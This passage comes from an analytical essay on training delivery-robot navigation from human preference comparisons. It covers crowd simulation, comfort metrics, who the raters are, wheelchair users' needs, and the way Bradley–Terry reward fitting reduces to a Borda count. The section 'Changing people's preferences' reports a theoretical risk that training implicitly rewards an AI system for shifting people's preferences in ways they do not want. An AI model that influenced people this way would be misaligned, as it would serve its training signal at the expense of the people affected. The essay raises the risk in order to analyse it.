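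Their remedy is to ask people for the reason behind their choice. The software represents each movement as a list of numbers and splits the list into a part that corresponds to the stated reason and a remainder. It then trains the reward model so that the first part accounts for the choice. This method needs no fixed list of features, unlike the system of Holk and colleagues. At best, it predicted preferences 1.5 times as accurately as other methods when the misleading correlations changed, and its policies performed twice as well on new tasks.

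In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of controlling a small wheeled robot in 320 runs with real people. They had planned to include policies from reinforcement learning, but most of those trained with social costs coped badly with the real world and often failed to reach their goals. One popular policy they considered took two seconds per decision on the robot's computer. These results don't show that the rewards were at fault, because the policies had learned in simulation and the simulated people may have been part of the problem.

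### A crowd that ignores the robot

Simulated pedestrians in this research usually follow ORCA, short for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance. Each walker continually works out whether its current course will lead to a collision within a set time. If so, it finds *u*, the smallest change in the relative velocity of the two walkers that would prevent the collision, and makes half of that change itself:

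$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \tfrac{1}{2}u$$

If two people walking towards each other need to move apart sideways at 0.4 metres per second, each contributes 0.2. The rule works because both people follow it. In a crowd, each walker picks the velocity closest to the one they want that still satisfies the rule for everyone nearby.

In FAPL's simulator, the pedestrians avoid each other but not the robot. Wang and colleagues also tested a robot controlled by ORCA, which assumes that when two agents are about to collide, each will make half of the change in velocity needed to avoid it. Because the pedestrians didn't make their half, the robot collided so often that the team left it out of the comfort results.

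This arrangement keeps the robot from learning to force people aside. If the crowd always made way, a robot trained on the hand-written reward could drive straight at people without penalty, as long as they moved at least 20 cm away in time.

But real people do make room, and a robot trained not to expect this may wait or take detours unnecessarily. In a dense crowd it may find no gap and stop. The tests use the same simulated crowd as the training, so a low collision rate shows only that the robot can avoid people who take no notice of it, not how often it would make people swerve or wait.

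Some researchers let the simulated crowd react to the robot and use the reward to penalise disturbing people. Soualhi and colleagues describe one earlier reward that penalises a robot both for clearing people out of its path too often and for being too passive. With another, robots learn to negotiate their way through, for example by beeping. The result then depends on how the simulated people are programmed to respond. Soualhi and colleagues still use 15 ORCA pedestrians in their 2026 work. They cite evidence that the choice of simulator matters little, for example when the pedestrians instead follow a model of attracting and repelling forces. Even so, real pedestrians may not behave like either model.

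*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes some of the ways people differ from these formulas. The team put a talking robot head in a large British church for three days. Many visitors did not notice it, and others gathered round it and disrupted the flow of people through the building. A couple taking photographs leaned on the stand that held its microphone. One visitor happily talked to ChatGPT on a phone but avoided the robot so as not to be seen using AI in public. Another did not want it to start talking because they were afraid of spoiling the quiet for everyone else.

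The robot could not move, and the evidence is one researcher's field notes, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would avoid a delivery robot. But it is enough to show that "ignores the robot" and "avoids a collision with the robot" poorly summarise what people do. Blair and colleagues also expect people's ideas about robots to develop as they meet more robots. Raters' comparisons from a robot's first month could therefore be out of date a year later.

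### Changing people's preferences

The robot may contribute to changes in people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this problem for AI systems in general. Most training methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed. When preferences can change and the system's actions affect how they change, this assumption can implicitly reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

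Suppose the man on the pavement objects to robots passing him at 40 cm, but no longer minds after three months of it. The robot has treated him badly every day by his original preferences, but it is now doing nothing wrong by his later ones, which he developed because it ignored the original ones. The paper compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change, all of which either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious. A robot forbidden to change anyone's preferences could presumably never go out, since people get used to whatever they meet often.

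A robot's ratings can also improve because the people who dislike it leave. If seven regular users of a street rate their comfort at 6 out of 7 and the other three rate it at 2, the average is 4.8. If those three switch to another street, the average rises to 6.0, although nobody has become more comfortable.

FAPL's policy cannot learn to have such effects, because its simulated pedestrians have no preferences and its raters only watch short recordings. The risk would arise if an operator kept retraining a robot on ratings from people who met it every day. The paper's argument is theoretical and is not based on observations of robots in shared spaces.

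### FAPL's results

When Wang and colleagues tested FAPL in 2022, they compared it with three robots trained on the hand-written reward. CADRL came from the MIT group and SARL from the Lausanne group. The third, RGL, predicts how people and robot will affect each other's movement. They also included APL, a version of FAPL without the keyboard demonstrations and the exploration phase. Each robot made 500 simulated trips for each size of crowd. These are the results with 15 pedestrians:

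| Robot | Reward | Discomfort frequency | Average trip time | Time too close per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | Hand-written | 0.435 | 41.3 s | 18.0 s |
| SARL | Hand-written | 0.251 | 38.7 s | 9.7 s |
| RGL | Hand-written | 0.474 | 32.7 s | 15.5 s |
| APL | From comparisons | 0.061 | 31.9 s | 1.9 s |
| FAPL | From comparisons | 0.048 | 34.1 s | 1.6 s |

Discomfort frequency is the share of a trip that the robot spends closer than 0.3 m to a person. The last column is this share multiplied by the average trip time, so it is approximate. FAPL's robot spent under two seconds per trip too close to someone, compared with roughly 10 to 18 seconds for the three robots with the hand-written reward. It was also faster than two of them. With five pedestrians, its discomfort frequency was 0.018, compared with 0.137 to 0.288 for the other three.

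But the comparison is unfair to the rivals. Their reward penalised distances below 0.2 m, while the comfort measure counted everything below 0.3 m. A robot that passed everyone at 0.25 m would lose no reward in training, yet every pass would count as too close in the test. Wang and colleagues could have trained the rivals with a threshold of 0.3 m, or also reported the time spent below 0.2 m. Without either, we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from human judgement rather than the mismatched thresholds.

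The robots also had a 90-degree field of view, whereas earlier work had assumed that they could detect people all around them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this hurt RGL, which was built for a full view and precise knowledge of people's speed. The trip times also have a problem, because CADRL's average was 41.3 seconds even though trips were supposed to time out after 40.

FAPL's demonstrations and exploration phase mainly helped the policy learn sooner from the same number of answers. Most of FAPL's advantage did not depend on them, since APL, which lacks both, had nearly the same discomfort frequency and was two seconds faster.

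The team then tried FAPL, APL and SARL on a real robot. They divided ten participants into two groups, and each group walked around with the robot under each policy in three scenarios, for a total of 18 tests. Participants did not know which policy was running. After each test they rated comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5, which gave 90 sets of ratings, 30 for each policy.

FAPL scored clearly higher for comfort than the other two policies only among participants who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 m of the robot. The other participants gave all three policies middling scores, which the researchers plausibly attribute to a lack of direct experience. Naturalness ratings were similar in both groups, apparently because everyone could hear the noise the robot made when it stopped suddenly.

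But whether someone ends up close to a robot depends partly on the robot. One that keeps its distance gets close mainly to people who walk up to it, while one that crowds people also gets close to those who would rather avoid it. The participants who rated FAPL from close range may therefore already have been more at ease with robots. But if FAPL spared some people a close encounter, their middling scores understate how well it did. The trial is encouraging evidence for FAPL, but ten people are too few to establish how large its advantage is.

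### Measuring comfort

Suppose the delivery robot comes up behind the man on the pavement and passes him at 25 cm. He is startled and steps towards the wall, and later he decides that he doesn't want robots on his street. Each measure of comfort captures a different part of this:

| Measure | What it captures | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance count | A pass closer than 0.3 m | The surprise of being overtaken from behind |
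| Questionnaire | His opinion, if someone asks him | Details he has forgotten, and people who don't stop to answer |
| Bodily signals | Sudden arousal as the robot passes | Whether the arousal was unpleasant, and his later objection |
| Who gave way | His step towards the wall | Whether he minded taking it |

*Principles and guidelines for evaluating social robot navigation* (2025) lists comfort as one of eight principles, separate from safety, politeness and legibility (whether people can tell what the robot intends to do). *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from January 2020 to July 2025 that proposed navigation algorithms, and only 46 reported a social metric. Sixteen surveyed people on the spot, but only six of those also tested another team's algorithm, so people in the other ten had no rival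 algorithm to compare with.

The choice of measures often looks arbitrary. Of the 69 papers that used any metric, 36 gave no reason for their choice. Of the 26 that claimed to beat rival algorithms, 22 used at most two metrics or compared against at most two rivals. Some papers combined several metrics into a weighted score, and Chhetri and colleagues found the weights arbitrary in every case. Like a reward function, such a score sets how much speed is worth giving up for comfort.

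The four most common social metrics in the review were the minimum distance to a person, the share of a trip that respects personal space, a cost for entering that space, and the estimated risk of collision. Software can calculate all of them from recorded movements, which makes them easy to calculate and repeatable. But a count of the time spent within 30 cm of a person treats a second at 29 cm the same as a second at 5 cm. It also gives a perfect score to a robot that always stays 31 cm away, which is closer than the 36 cm that Neggers and colleagues counted as comfortable.

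Discomfort frequency, the share of the trip that the robot spends too close to pedestrians, can also fall without any benefit to them. A robot that is too close for 3 seconds of a 30-second trip scores 0.1. If it then waits in an empty corner for another 30 seconds, its score falls to 0.05.

Researchers also disagree about which trips to count. Soualhi and colleagues calculate social metrics only for trips on which the robot reached its goal, because failed trips are often shorter and would distort the averages. In *RESONATE*, Trepella and colleagues include every run, reasoning that the robot affects people whether or not it arrives. Leaving out failures separates comfort from success, but it also omits trips on which the robot crowded people and then hit them. Reporting the metrics both with and without failed trips would be better.

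**Questionnaires.** Questionnaires can capture subjective reactions that distance metrics miss. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) conclude that numerical metrics capture some aspects of a robot's behaviour but represent important subjective factors poorly. They calculated 11 metrics for each of 24 recorded runs of a real robot among people, and asked 70 people to rate how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and far-sighted the robot was. They then grouped similar runs, first by the metrics and then by the ratings, and checked whether the groups matched. They repeated this for all 2,047 possible combinations of the metrics.

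The raters watched animations from above rather than meeting the robot, so their ratings are an imperfect guide to comfort. With 2,047 combinations and only 24 runs, some combinations could match the ratings by chance.

*RESONATE* has the advantage that the 30 people who walked around the robot also rated it. But they were volunteers who wore tracking frames around their necks in a 4-by-5-metre area and filled in the survey at the end. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) warns that people may give the answers they think researchers expect, and may struggle to recall states that fluctuate, such as stress. Pedestrians on their way to work have less reason to please the researchers, but they may refuse to stop for a survey.

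**Bodily signals.** Sensors can record a reaction while it happens. *SRL Proxemics* (2026) studied wearable robotic limbs, using electrodes on the forearm to measure skin conductance, which rises with arousal. The software compared peak conductance between one and five seconds after each phase of movement with the level in the five seconds before. This can detect a brief fright that the person has forgotten by the time they fill in the questionnaire.

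Arousal can come from fear, surprise or delight, and the researchers paired the signal with questionnaires on perceived safety and trust. The timing would be a problem on a busy pavement, where a bicycle or a dog might cause the peak that the software attributes to the robot. People who meet the robot by chance don't wear electrodes, so the data would come from volunteers who know a study is under way.

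*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* tracks how people turn away from their goals and change speed. These measurements show whether the robot or the person adjusted, which a distance count can't show. If a person jumps aside and the gap grows to 50 cm, a distance count would score the robot's pass as comfortable.

To measure a detour, researchers need to know where the person was heading. They can assign goals in a laboratory, but on a pavement they would have to guess. A detour also doesn't show how the person felt about it. The study adds a questionnaire about workload.

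The study also counts how many goals the person and the robot each reach per second, and averages the two rates into a team score. Suppose a robot becomes more assertive and its rate rises from 0.06 to 0.09 goals per second, while the person's falls from 0.10 to 0.08. The team score rises from 0.080 to 0.085, even though the robot has caused the person to get less done.

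## Whose judgements train the robot

At least five parties have a stake in a delivery robot. The developer designs and trains it, the operator runs it on the street and earns money from its trips, the customer waits for the parcel, the rater answers the comparison queries, and the passer-by meets the robot without choosing to. If a more assertive robot makes more deliveries while the people around it get less done, the operator gains and the pedestrians lose. One person can have several of these roles, as when a customer has to walk around someone else's robot, but the roles differ greatly in how much influence they give over what the robot does.

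### Who decides what

Wang and colleagues describe FAPL's training in enough detail to show who made each decision:

| Stage | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | What a competent trip looks like | The authors, who drove all 500 runs |
| Simulated crowd | How pedestrians move and react | The authors |
| Reward model's inputs | Which facts the model can connect with an answer | The authors |
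| Choice of pairs | Which questions to ask | Software, by a rule the authors chose |
| Comparisons | Which segment is better | Ten students or professionals in robotics |
| Simulated tests | How close is too close | The authors, who took 0.3 m from earlier research |
| Trial with a real robot | How comfortable and natural it felt | Ten participants |

No operator, customer or passer-by appears in the table. The trial participants came closest to passers-by, but they had volunteered and walked between assigned points in a controlled space. A commercial operator would also make decisions that no rater sees, such as how many robots share a street.

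The ten raters gave 1,500 answers for FAPL and another 1,500 for its simpler version, APL. If they divided the work equally, each supplied a tenth of the answers used to train each reward model. One rater who strongly dislikes, say, robots that pass on the left could affect how the robot treats everyone it meets.

Developers can also limit what raters can express. De Heuvel and colleagues chose which paths people could compare and gave their own hand-written reward 80% of the weight. Like passers-by, though, their participants in virtual reality had to judge the robot without knowing where it was going, because the displays did not mark its destination.

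Some studies ask raters for judgements that are not their own. *CRED* (2026) introduces a way of designing comparison queries and tests it on navigation and tabletop tasks. The researchers told participants that the robot could drive over grass but that this might use more energy. They worded the instructions to fix the correct reward function in advance, so they could check how accurately the software recovered it. In the navigation task, the new method recovered it more accurately than the two methods it was compared with. This is a sound test of the software, but the participants were largely passing on the researchers' preferences.

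Diehl and colleagues showed online raters an overhead view of a robot guiding a person, and asked how competent they thought that person found the robot. The 83% improvement in perceived competence therefore reflects the raters' estimates of what the person being guided would think.

Language models can also translate people's judgements into the reward. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants looked at images and wrote how fast the robot should go, how much distance it should keep and whether it should take a short or long route. GPT-4o and Mistral Large then turned these remarks into rules and numerical weights. Participants rated the results positively, but they were rating a description of the robot's behaviour, because the robot did not act on the results during the user study.

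*The Robot's Inner Critic* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, instead of people to assign a reward to each of a robot's actions. The software then replaces the weak ones. Fifty people rated the finished behaviour at 4.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for behaviour without the revisions. The robot's tasks were social ones, such as guiding someone to an empty seat, so the result may not carry over to driving through a crowd. It is still fair evidence that a model's scores can agree with the average viewer, though an average can't show whether they also agree with people who differ from that viewer.

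### Who took part

| Study | What participants did | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, raters | Compared segments | 10 students or professionals in robotics |
| Wang and colleagues, trial | Walked near the robot | 8 men and 2 women, mean age 21.9 |
| Choi and colleagues | Compared robots in a café | 3 robotics researchers and 2 designers |
| de Heuvel and colleagues | Compared paths on three displays | 21 men and 10 women, mean age 24.6 |
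| *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* | Wrote preferences | Mean age 29.5 |
| Diehl and colleagues, online test | Rated videos | 40 people from North America in each of two phases, mean age 37.2 |
| *The Robot's Inner Critic* | Rated finished behaviour | 28 men and 22 women from English-native countries, mean age 42.2 |

The people who met a robot in person or in virtual reality were young, and most were men. Given the published averages and standard deviations, nobody in the FAPL trial can have been older than 27, and nobody in the study of displays can have been much older than 45. The online participants were older, but they only watched recordings.

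The people giving the judgements were not all robotics specialists. On a scale from 1 to 7, de Heuvel's participants rated their experience with robotics at 3.6 on average, and Diehl's online raters put their familiarity with robots at 2.9. Both groups had normal or corrected vision, which Diehl and colleagues required of participants.

Recruiting raters at random would not fix this. If one pedestrian in 50 used a wheelchair, a random group of ten raters would include no wheelchair users 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Researchers who want to know what wheelchair users think have to recruit them deliberately.

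### People who happen to be there

In *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues argue that research on human–robot interaction had concentrated on laboratory studies and should also cover people who never set out to deal with a robot, whom they call "incidentally copresent persons". The paper proposes a one-day workshop, with delivery robots as its main example, and identifies a gap in research without presenting new evidence. Field studies have since begun to fill that gap.

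For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) followed commercial delivery robots in the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton. The robots are knee-high and weigh about 35 kg. The researchers recorded about 12 hours of video, partly by ordering deliveries themselves and following the robot from the shop. People rarely paid the robots any attention. One person interrupted their walk to press a pedestrian-crossing button for a robot, another grabbed a robot's antenna and pulled it, and some children stood in a robot's way while they inspected it.

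Pelikan and colleagues conclude that robots get through a street partly because people on it let them pass. This matters for training because a rater watching a recording of a smooth delivery sees a capable robot and may not notice the small adjustments people made for it. The researchers did not count those adjustments, and 12 hours in two towns is too little to show how common they are.

In August 2023, 498 people walked past one of two working cleaning robots in an underground passage in Ulm, Germany. Video showed that 91% of them looked at the robot and 55% changed course. Of those who changed course, 95% started to do so more than 1.2 m away. FAPL's discomfort frequency counts only time within 0.3 m, so it would miss nearly all of these detours. 64% of people changed course around the larger robot and 48% around the smaller one, although the larger one also took up more of the passage.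 The percentages are rough because two people who coded the same footage often disagreed about who had changed course.

In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to involve passers-by. They drove a remote-controlled robot, labelled as making a delivery, around a university campus in Sydney and pretended that a puddle with leaves in it had confused the robot. A pair of lenses then opened on top of the robot. Anyone who bent down and looked through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help.

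In 15.5 hours, people helped the robot 29 times. Based on average foot traffic, roughly 13,000 people passed in that time. People helped about once for every 900 passers-by on the busiest path and once for every 200 at the two quieter places. These rates are probably a little too low, because the team kept driving the robot back to its starting point and had counted foot traffic from only 15 minutes of video per location. Even so, nearly everyone walked on, and most did not appear to notice the robot.

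The team interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot and 21 who had noticed it but left. Of those 21, nine had not realised it needed help, three were in a hurry, and nine understood it was in difficulty but did not get involved. Five of this last group thought of the robot as somebody else's property. Thirteen of the people who had engaged described the experience positively.

Those interviews let the team answer its question about helping, but they would be poor training data because more than half come from the tiny share of passers-by who chose to approach the robot. People who never looked up gave no opinion, and their comfort matters just as much if the robot drives behind them.

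Campuses are also unusual because the people who pass delivery robots are often their customers too. The robots first went into commercial service on American campuses in early 2019, according to *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists*, and they use paths designed for walkers and cyclists. *Reported pedestrian and bicyclist comfort with sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions* (2025) surveyed a college population that knew the robots both from food deliveries and from meeting them on the way to class. These people may put up with a robot in their way because robots also bring them food, whereas a pensioner on a city pavement may get no benefit from them.

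### People with mobility disabilities

In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who can't simply step aside for a robot. The participants were aged 19 to 52, and most used a manual or powered wheelchair. The researchers then interviewed eight robotics practitioners, four from industry and four from universities. Finally, they held four workshops in which a disabled person and a practitioner designed a public robot together.

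The study took place entirely by video call. The researchers showed the disabled participants a video of a working delivery robot and asked how its size, speed and way of avoiding people would affect them, and how narrow, sloping, crowded or snowy pavements would change those effects. One comparison was between a FedEx robot almost 1.5 m tall and a Starship robot about 0.55 m tall.

All 15 participants worried about the lack of space on pavements. Ten described what they might have to do if a robot did not make way, such as backing up, going onto the grass or leaving the pavement. One wheelchair user asked whether she would be able to get back up afterwards. Another said his chair could sink into wet grass.

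Everyone also worried about robots blocking dropped kerbs, the short ramps between pavement and road. This has already happened to Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who could not get off the road because a delivery robot had stopped on the ramp. The company briefly withdrew its robot, but some people accused her of whining because no car had hit her, and for the same reason the incident would not have been included in a count of collisions.

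Three participants pointed out that a robot that stops to let them pass may block their wheelchair's path. They would then have to steer around it, which takes time and effort in a manual chair. If the delivery robot stops on the two-metre pavement, a rater may well consider it polite even though a wheelchair user would find it in the way.

Fourteen of the 15 participants reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one pavement. The participants did not agree on the best size. Large robots seemed more frightening and took up more room, but a wheelchair user might not see a small one in time. One participant preferred a taller robot because she could reach the top of it.

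Nine participants doubted that robots would know how to navigate around mobility aids, which move differently from people on foot. Their concern applies to FAPL, whose simulator lets every pedestrian move in any direction at any moment, which a wheelchair can't do. The reward model's input also doesn't show whether a person is walking or using a wheelchair. If wheelchair users replaced all ten raters, they could object to a robot that stops in front of a wheelchair, but the model couldn't apply that objection only to encounters with wheelchairs.

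The interviews are good evidence of problems that developers overlook, but weaker evidence of how often those problems occur, because participants were mostly imagining encounters from pictures and videos. Despite these problems, 12 of the 15 participants were interested in using a delivery robot, though they felt that delivery alone did little for disabled people. Several liked the idea of robots that clear snow.

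### Why the accommodations were missing

The practitioners did not claim that accessibility was technically impossible. An engineer at a large company said it prioritised work that combined high impact with low effort. The company measured impact by the number of people affected, so work for a minority got lower priority. A product manager at a start-up said that many young companies either didn't know the requirements or would run out of money before they could meet them and finish a first robot. Others described companies that dealt with accessibility only after something had gone wrong.

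Accessibility is harder to add late. Practitioners who had tried had run into incompatible hardware and software. Several also said they lacked usable guidelines like those for websites. All eight thought companies should involve disabled people early, and four warned that neglecting accessibility could damage a company's reputation. Eight people, half of them from universities, can't represent an industry, but those who worked in it had little reason to exaggerate its failings.

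A reward model can disregard a minority's preferences without anyone intending it to. Suppose 980 of 1,000 answers come from people on foot, 80% of whom prefer a robot that stops to one that pulls in by the wall. The other 20 come from wheelchair users, who all prefer it to pull in. Stopping still wins 78.4% of the answers, and adding the wheelchair users' answers reduces its lead in the Bradley–Terry model only from 1.39 to 1.29. The robot will keep stopping in front of wheelchairs unless the software combines conflicting answers differently.

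The workshops showed how easily a well-meaning developer can misjudge what someone else values. A powered-wheelchair user, whom the paper calls Adrianne, wanted a robot to fetch groceries. With a human assistant she could collect five items in about 20 minutes, and the roboticist admitted that a robot would be slower. She said three times as long would be fine, because she would not have to inconvenience anybody. She was willing to spend at least 40 extra minutes to be independent, but a reward function based on efficiency would have counted that time as a loss.

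In another workshop, a woman who walks with canes wanted a robot that adjusted its height so that she could reach for it without losing her balance. The roboticist feared that a shape-changing robot would frighten older people. The roboticist may have been right, but there were no older people at the workshop to ask.

### Other groups

Han and colleagues cite interviews in which people with visual impairments called mobile service robots "dangerous" and "unfamiliar moving obstacles" because they could not predict what the robots would do. Some preferences may also conflict. Most of Han's participants liked the idea of robots that announce themselves aloud, but the researchers caution that voice interaction may not suit people with visual impairments. Blind people also can't answer queries that ask them to compare two videos, so researchers would have to use another method, such as asking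 them to walk past a real robot and describe each pass.

The FAPL trial and the study of displays had age limits, so neither can show how pensioners would react. Someone who walks slowly or falls easily might want the robot to keep farther away than a student would, but neither study measured this difference.

**Children.** The children who blocked a robot in Pelikan's recordings were curious about it, and raters in their twenties are unlikely to foresee everything a curious child might do. Research ethics make children hard to study. Pelikan and colleagues avoided filming them where they could, and Diehl and colleagues recruited only adults. Adults therefore judge robot behaviour on children's behalf, as when designers set the penalty a robot receives for hitting a child.

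**Cultures.** The experiments on distance that Nahum and colleagues reviewed do not show whether preferences transfer between cultures. The FAPL laboratory is at Purdue University in Indiana, but a review board at a university in Beijing approved the trial. If the raters were in Indiana and the participants in Beijing, the result would be some evidence that preferences transfer, but the paper does not report where the raters lived.

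A person's eye level may itself affect how they judge a robot. Some experimental evidence suggests that people find a medium-sized robot, though not a very small one, more threatening when they are sitting than when they are standing. Nearly all raters imagine themselves standing.

### Can raters stand in for passers-by?

Developers could reply that raters walk on pavements like everyone else, and some evidence supports them. Participants who came close to the robot in the FAPL trial found it more comfortable than the alternatives, although other people had answered the questions. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis suggesting that gender has little consistent effect on distance, so a surplus of male raters may do less harm than it seems to.

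Whether an answer transfers depends on the two options as well as on the people. Let *D* be how much more a passer-by likes an option than the rater does, measured in units of reward. The lead of option 1 over option 2 is then

$$\text{lead}_{\text{passer-by}} = \text{lead}_{\text{rater}} + D_1 - D_2$$

Suppose raters prefer stopping to pulling in by a lead of 1, so 73% of them choose stopping. A wheelchair user who has to steer around the stopped robot values stopping 2 less than the raters do, but values pulling in the same. The lead becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the chance that the wheelchair user chooses stopping is 27%. If the raters instead prefer no collision to a collision by a lead of 4.6, the same difference of 2 leaves a lead of 2.6, and the wheelchair user still has a 93% chance of choosing no collision.

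Raters' judgements can stand in for almost anyone's when one option is clearly terrible, but they are least reliable when the options are close. Developers most need human judgement in these close cases, because a hand-written rule can already penalise a collision.

If a passer-by has the same added dislike for every path, *D*₁ and *D*₂ cancel and the raters' answers transfer perfectly. The robot will then choose the path this person minds least, even if they mind all of them a great deal.

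Developers could test whether one group's preferences transfer to the other by giving both groups the same queries. They would have to repeat some queries within each group to avoid mistaking ordinary inconsistency for a difference between groups. A label such as "wheelchair user" would not fully predict a person's preferences, given how much Han's participants disagreed about size.

### People who stay away

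People who avoid robots can drop out of the data at every step. They are less likely to volunteer for a robot study. If they do volunteer, they may keep their distance, as some participants in the FAPL trial did, and have little to report. On the street, they may leave before an interviewer reaches them. Two of Han's participants said they might change their route to avoid a robot, in which case a camera on the robot would never record them.

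Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to be included. If a survey reaches half of the people who like the robot but only one in ten of those who dislike it, each answer from the first group counts as 2 and each from the second as 10. But researchers have to know these chances, which are hard to estimate for strangers on a pavement, and a few answers with a weight of 10 can swing the result. People who have stopped using the street have no chance of being included, so weighting cannot correct for their absence. Researchers would have to reach them another way, for example by writing to every household nearby.

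## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Even if researchers reached everyone who uses a street, including people who avoid robots, they would still have to combine conflicting answers to train one robot. The usual training procedure combines them without anyone deciding how. It pools the answers, ignores who gave them and fits one reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and the criterion the rater applied, if some judged comfort and others judged speed. In FAPL, the speed of the pedestrians is also hidden context, because raters could see it but the model's input did not include it. Raters'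 momentary lapses count too. By this definition, nearly every collection of human answers contains hidden context.

### A voting rule inside the formula

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward fitted to mixed answers ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count adds up how often it beats each of its rivals:

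$$B(a) = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) is the share of answers that favour *a* over *b*. With three options the count lies between 0 and 2. (The paper uses an average instead of a sum, which gives the same ranking.)

The proof starts from the way the software fits the model. Every answer pushes an option's reward up or down, and the fit settles when the pushes cancel. For option *a*, with fitted reward *r*(*a*), this happens when

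$$\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(b) - r(a)}} = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the expected number of rivals that *a* beats under the model, and the right side is its Borda count. Counting each option as tied with itself adds ½ to both sides. The left side is then the same function of *r*(*a*) for every option, giving the expected number of wins against all the options. This function increases with *r*(*a*), so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

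In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who was calculating tournament results in 1929. Zermelo assumed that all the results came from one set of true strengths. The newer theorem does not need that assumption, so it also covers people who disagree.

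The match with Borda count requires unlimited answers, raters who see every pair equally often, and a model that can give each option any reward. A best fit must also exist. If one option won every comparison, its reward would grow without limit, but a small penalty on large rewards prevents this without changing the ranking by Borda count. FAPL meets none of the first three conditions. It used 1,500 answers, favoured pairs its model was unsure about, and scored all movements with one network. For a real robot, Borda count therefore approximates how training combines conflicting preferences.

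### Ninety walkers and ten wheelchair users

Suppose 100 people use a pavement, and a delivery robot can pass them in three ways. Their utilities, meaning how good each pass is for them, are invented but use the same units for everyone:

| | Fast, close pass | Medium pass | Slow, wide pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 90 walkers | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Each of 10 wheelchair users | −10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

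The walkers slightly prefer a robot that passes quickly. But the wheelchair users can't step aside, and a fast, close pass could force them off the kerb.

In the first case, everyone always chooses the pass they prefer. The fast pass then wins 90% of its comparisons with each of the other two, and the medium pass wins 90% of its comparisons with the slow one. The Borda counts are 1.8 for the fast pass, 1.0 for the medium and 0.2 for the slow, so the robot learns to pass fast and close.

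The fitted rewards are 1.63 for the fast pass, 0 for the medium one and −1.63 for the slow one. With these, the model predicts that 84% of answers favour the fast pass over the medium one and 96% favour it over the slow one. The true figure is 90% in both cases, but the predictions still add up to the correct total of 1.8, as the theorem requires.

Other ways of combining the same preferences lead to other robots:

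| Rule | Fast | Medium | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count, error-free answers | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Fast |
| Average utility | −0.10 | 0.86 | 0.82 | Medium |
| Utility of the worst-off group | −10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Slow |
| Borda count, noisy answers | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.99 | Medium |

Here Borda count picks the fast pass, the only one to which a group strongly objects, even though Halpern and colleagues describe it as a rule that favours compromises to which no group strongly objects. Ten people can rank the fast pass last, but a comparison doesn't let them say that it is ten times worse than any other option. With error-free answers, the fast pass wins until wheelchair users make up half the people on the street. If the robot maximised average utility instead, the medium pass would beat the fast one once wheelchair users made up about 1%.

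### What noisy answers reveal

The last row of the table assumes that people's answers are noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A walker then chooses the fast pass over the medium one only 52.5% of the time, and over the slow one 55% of the time. A wheelchair user chooses the fast pass over the medium one about three times in 100,000.

In the pooled answers, the fast pass now loses narrowly to both alternatives, and the medium pass has the highest Borda count, although nobody's preferences have changed. The walkers hardly mind which pass they get, so their answers largely cancel out, and the ten people who do mind decide the result.

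This protection would disappear if everyone answered twice as consistently, so that each difference in utility counted double. The scores would then be 1.034 for the fast pass, 1.027 for the medium one and 0.939 for the slow one, and the robot would go back to passing fast. Clearer videos and more attentive raters could therefore make the robot worse for wheelchair users.

People must also make fewer errors when more is at stake, or their errors won't reveal how much they care. Suppose raters always know what they prefer but press a random button on a tenth of the questions. The scores become 1.72, 1.0 and 0.28, and the fast pass still wins easily. A wheelchair user who can't judge distances on a top-down video would also give inconsistent answers, and the software would treat the inconsistency as indifference.

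Strong preferences are hard to measure, even with ideal noise. A wheelchair user who values the fast pass at −10 chooses the medium pass 99.997% of the time, compared with 99.6% for one who values it at −5. The two users would rarely be distinguishable after a hundred answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people answer without error, no method can always recover the ranking of options by average utility. Their proof uses two options and two groups of equal size. Option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, option B is worth 3 to the first group and −1 to the second, so its average is 1. In another population, it is worth 1 and −3, so its average is −1. Half the people prefer B in both populations, so even unlimited comparisons can't show whether B is better or worse than A on average.

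Halpern and colleagues extend this to Bradley–Terry noise, where different populations can also produce identical percentages. They report that, for rules that receive one anonymous comparison per person, the worst-case shortfall from the best average utility grows as people more consistently choose what they like better.

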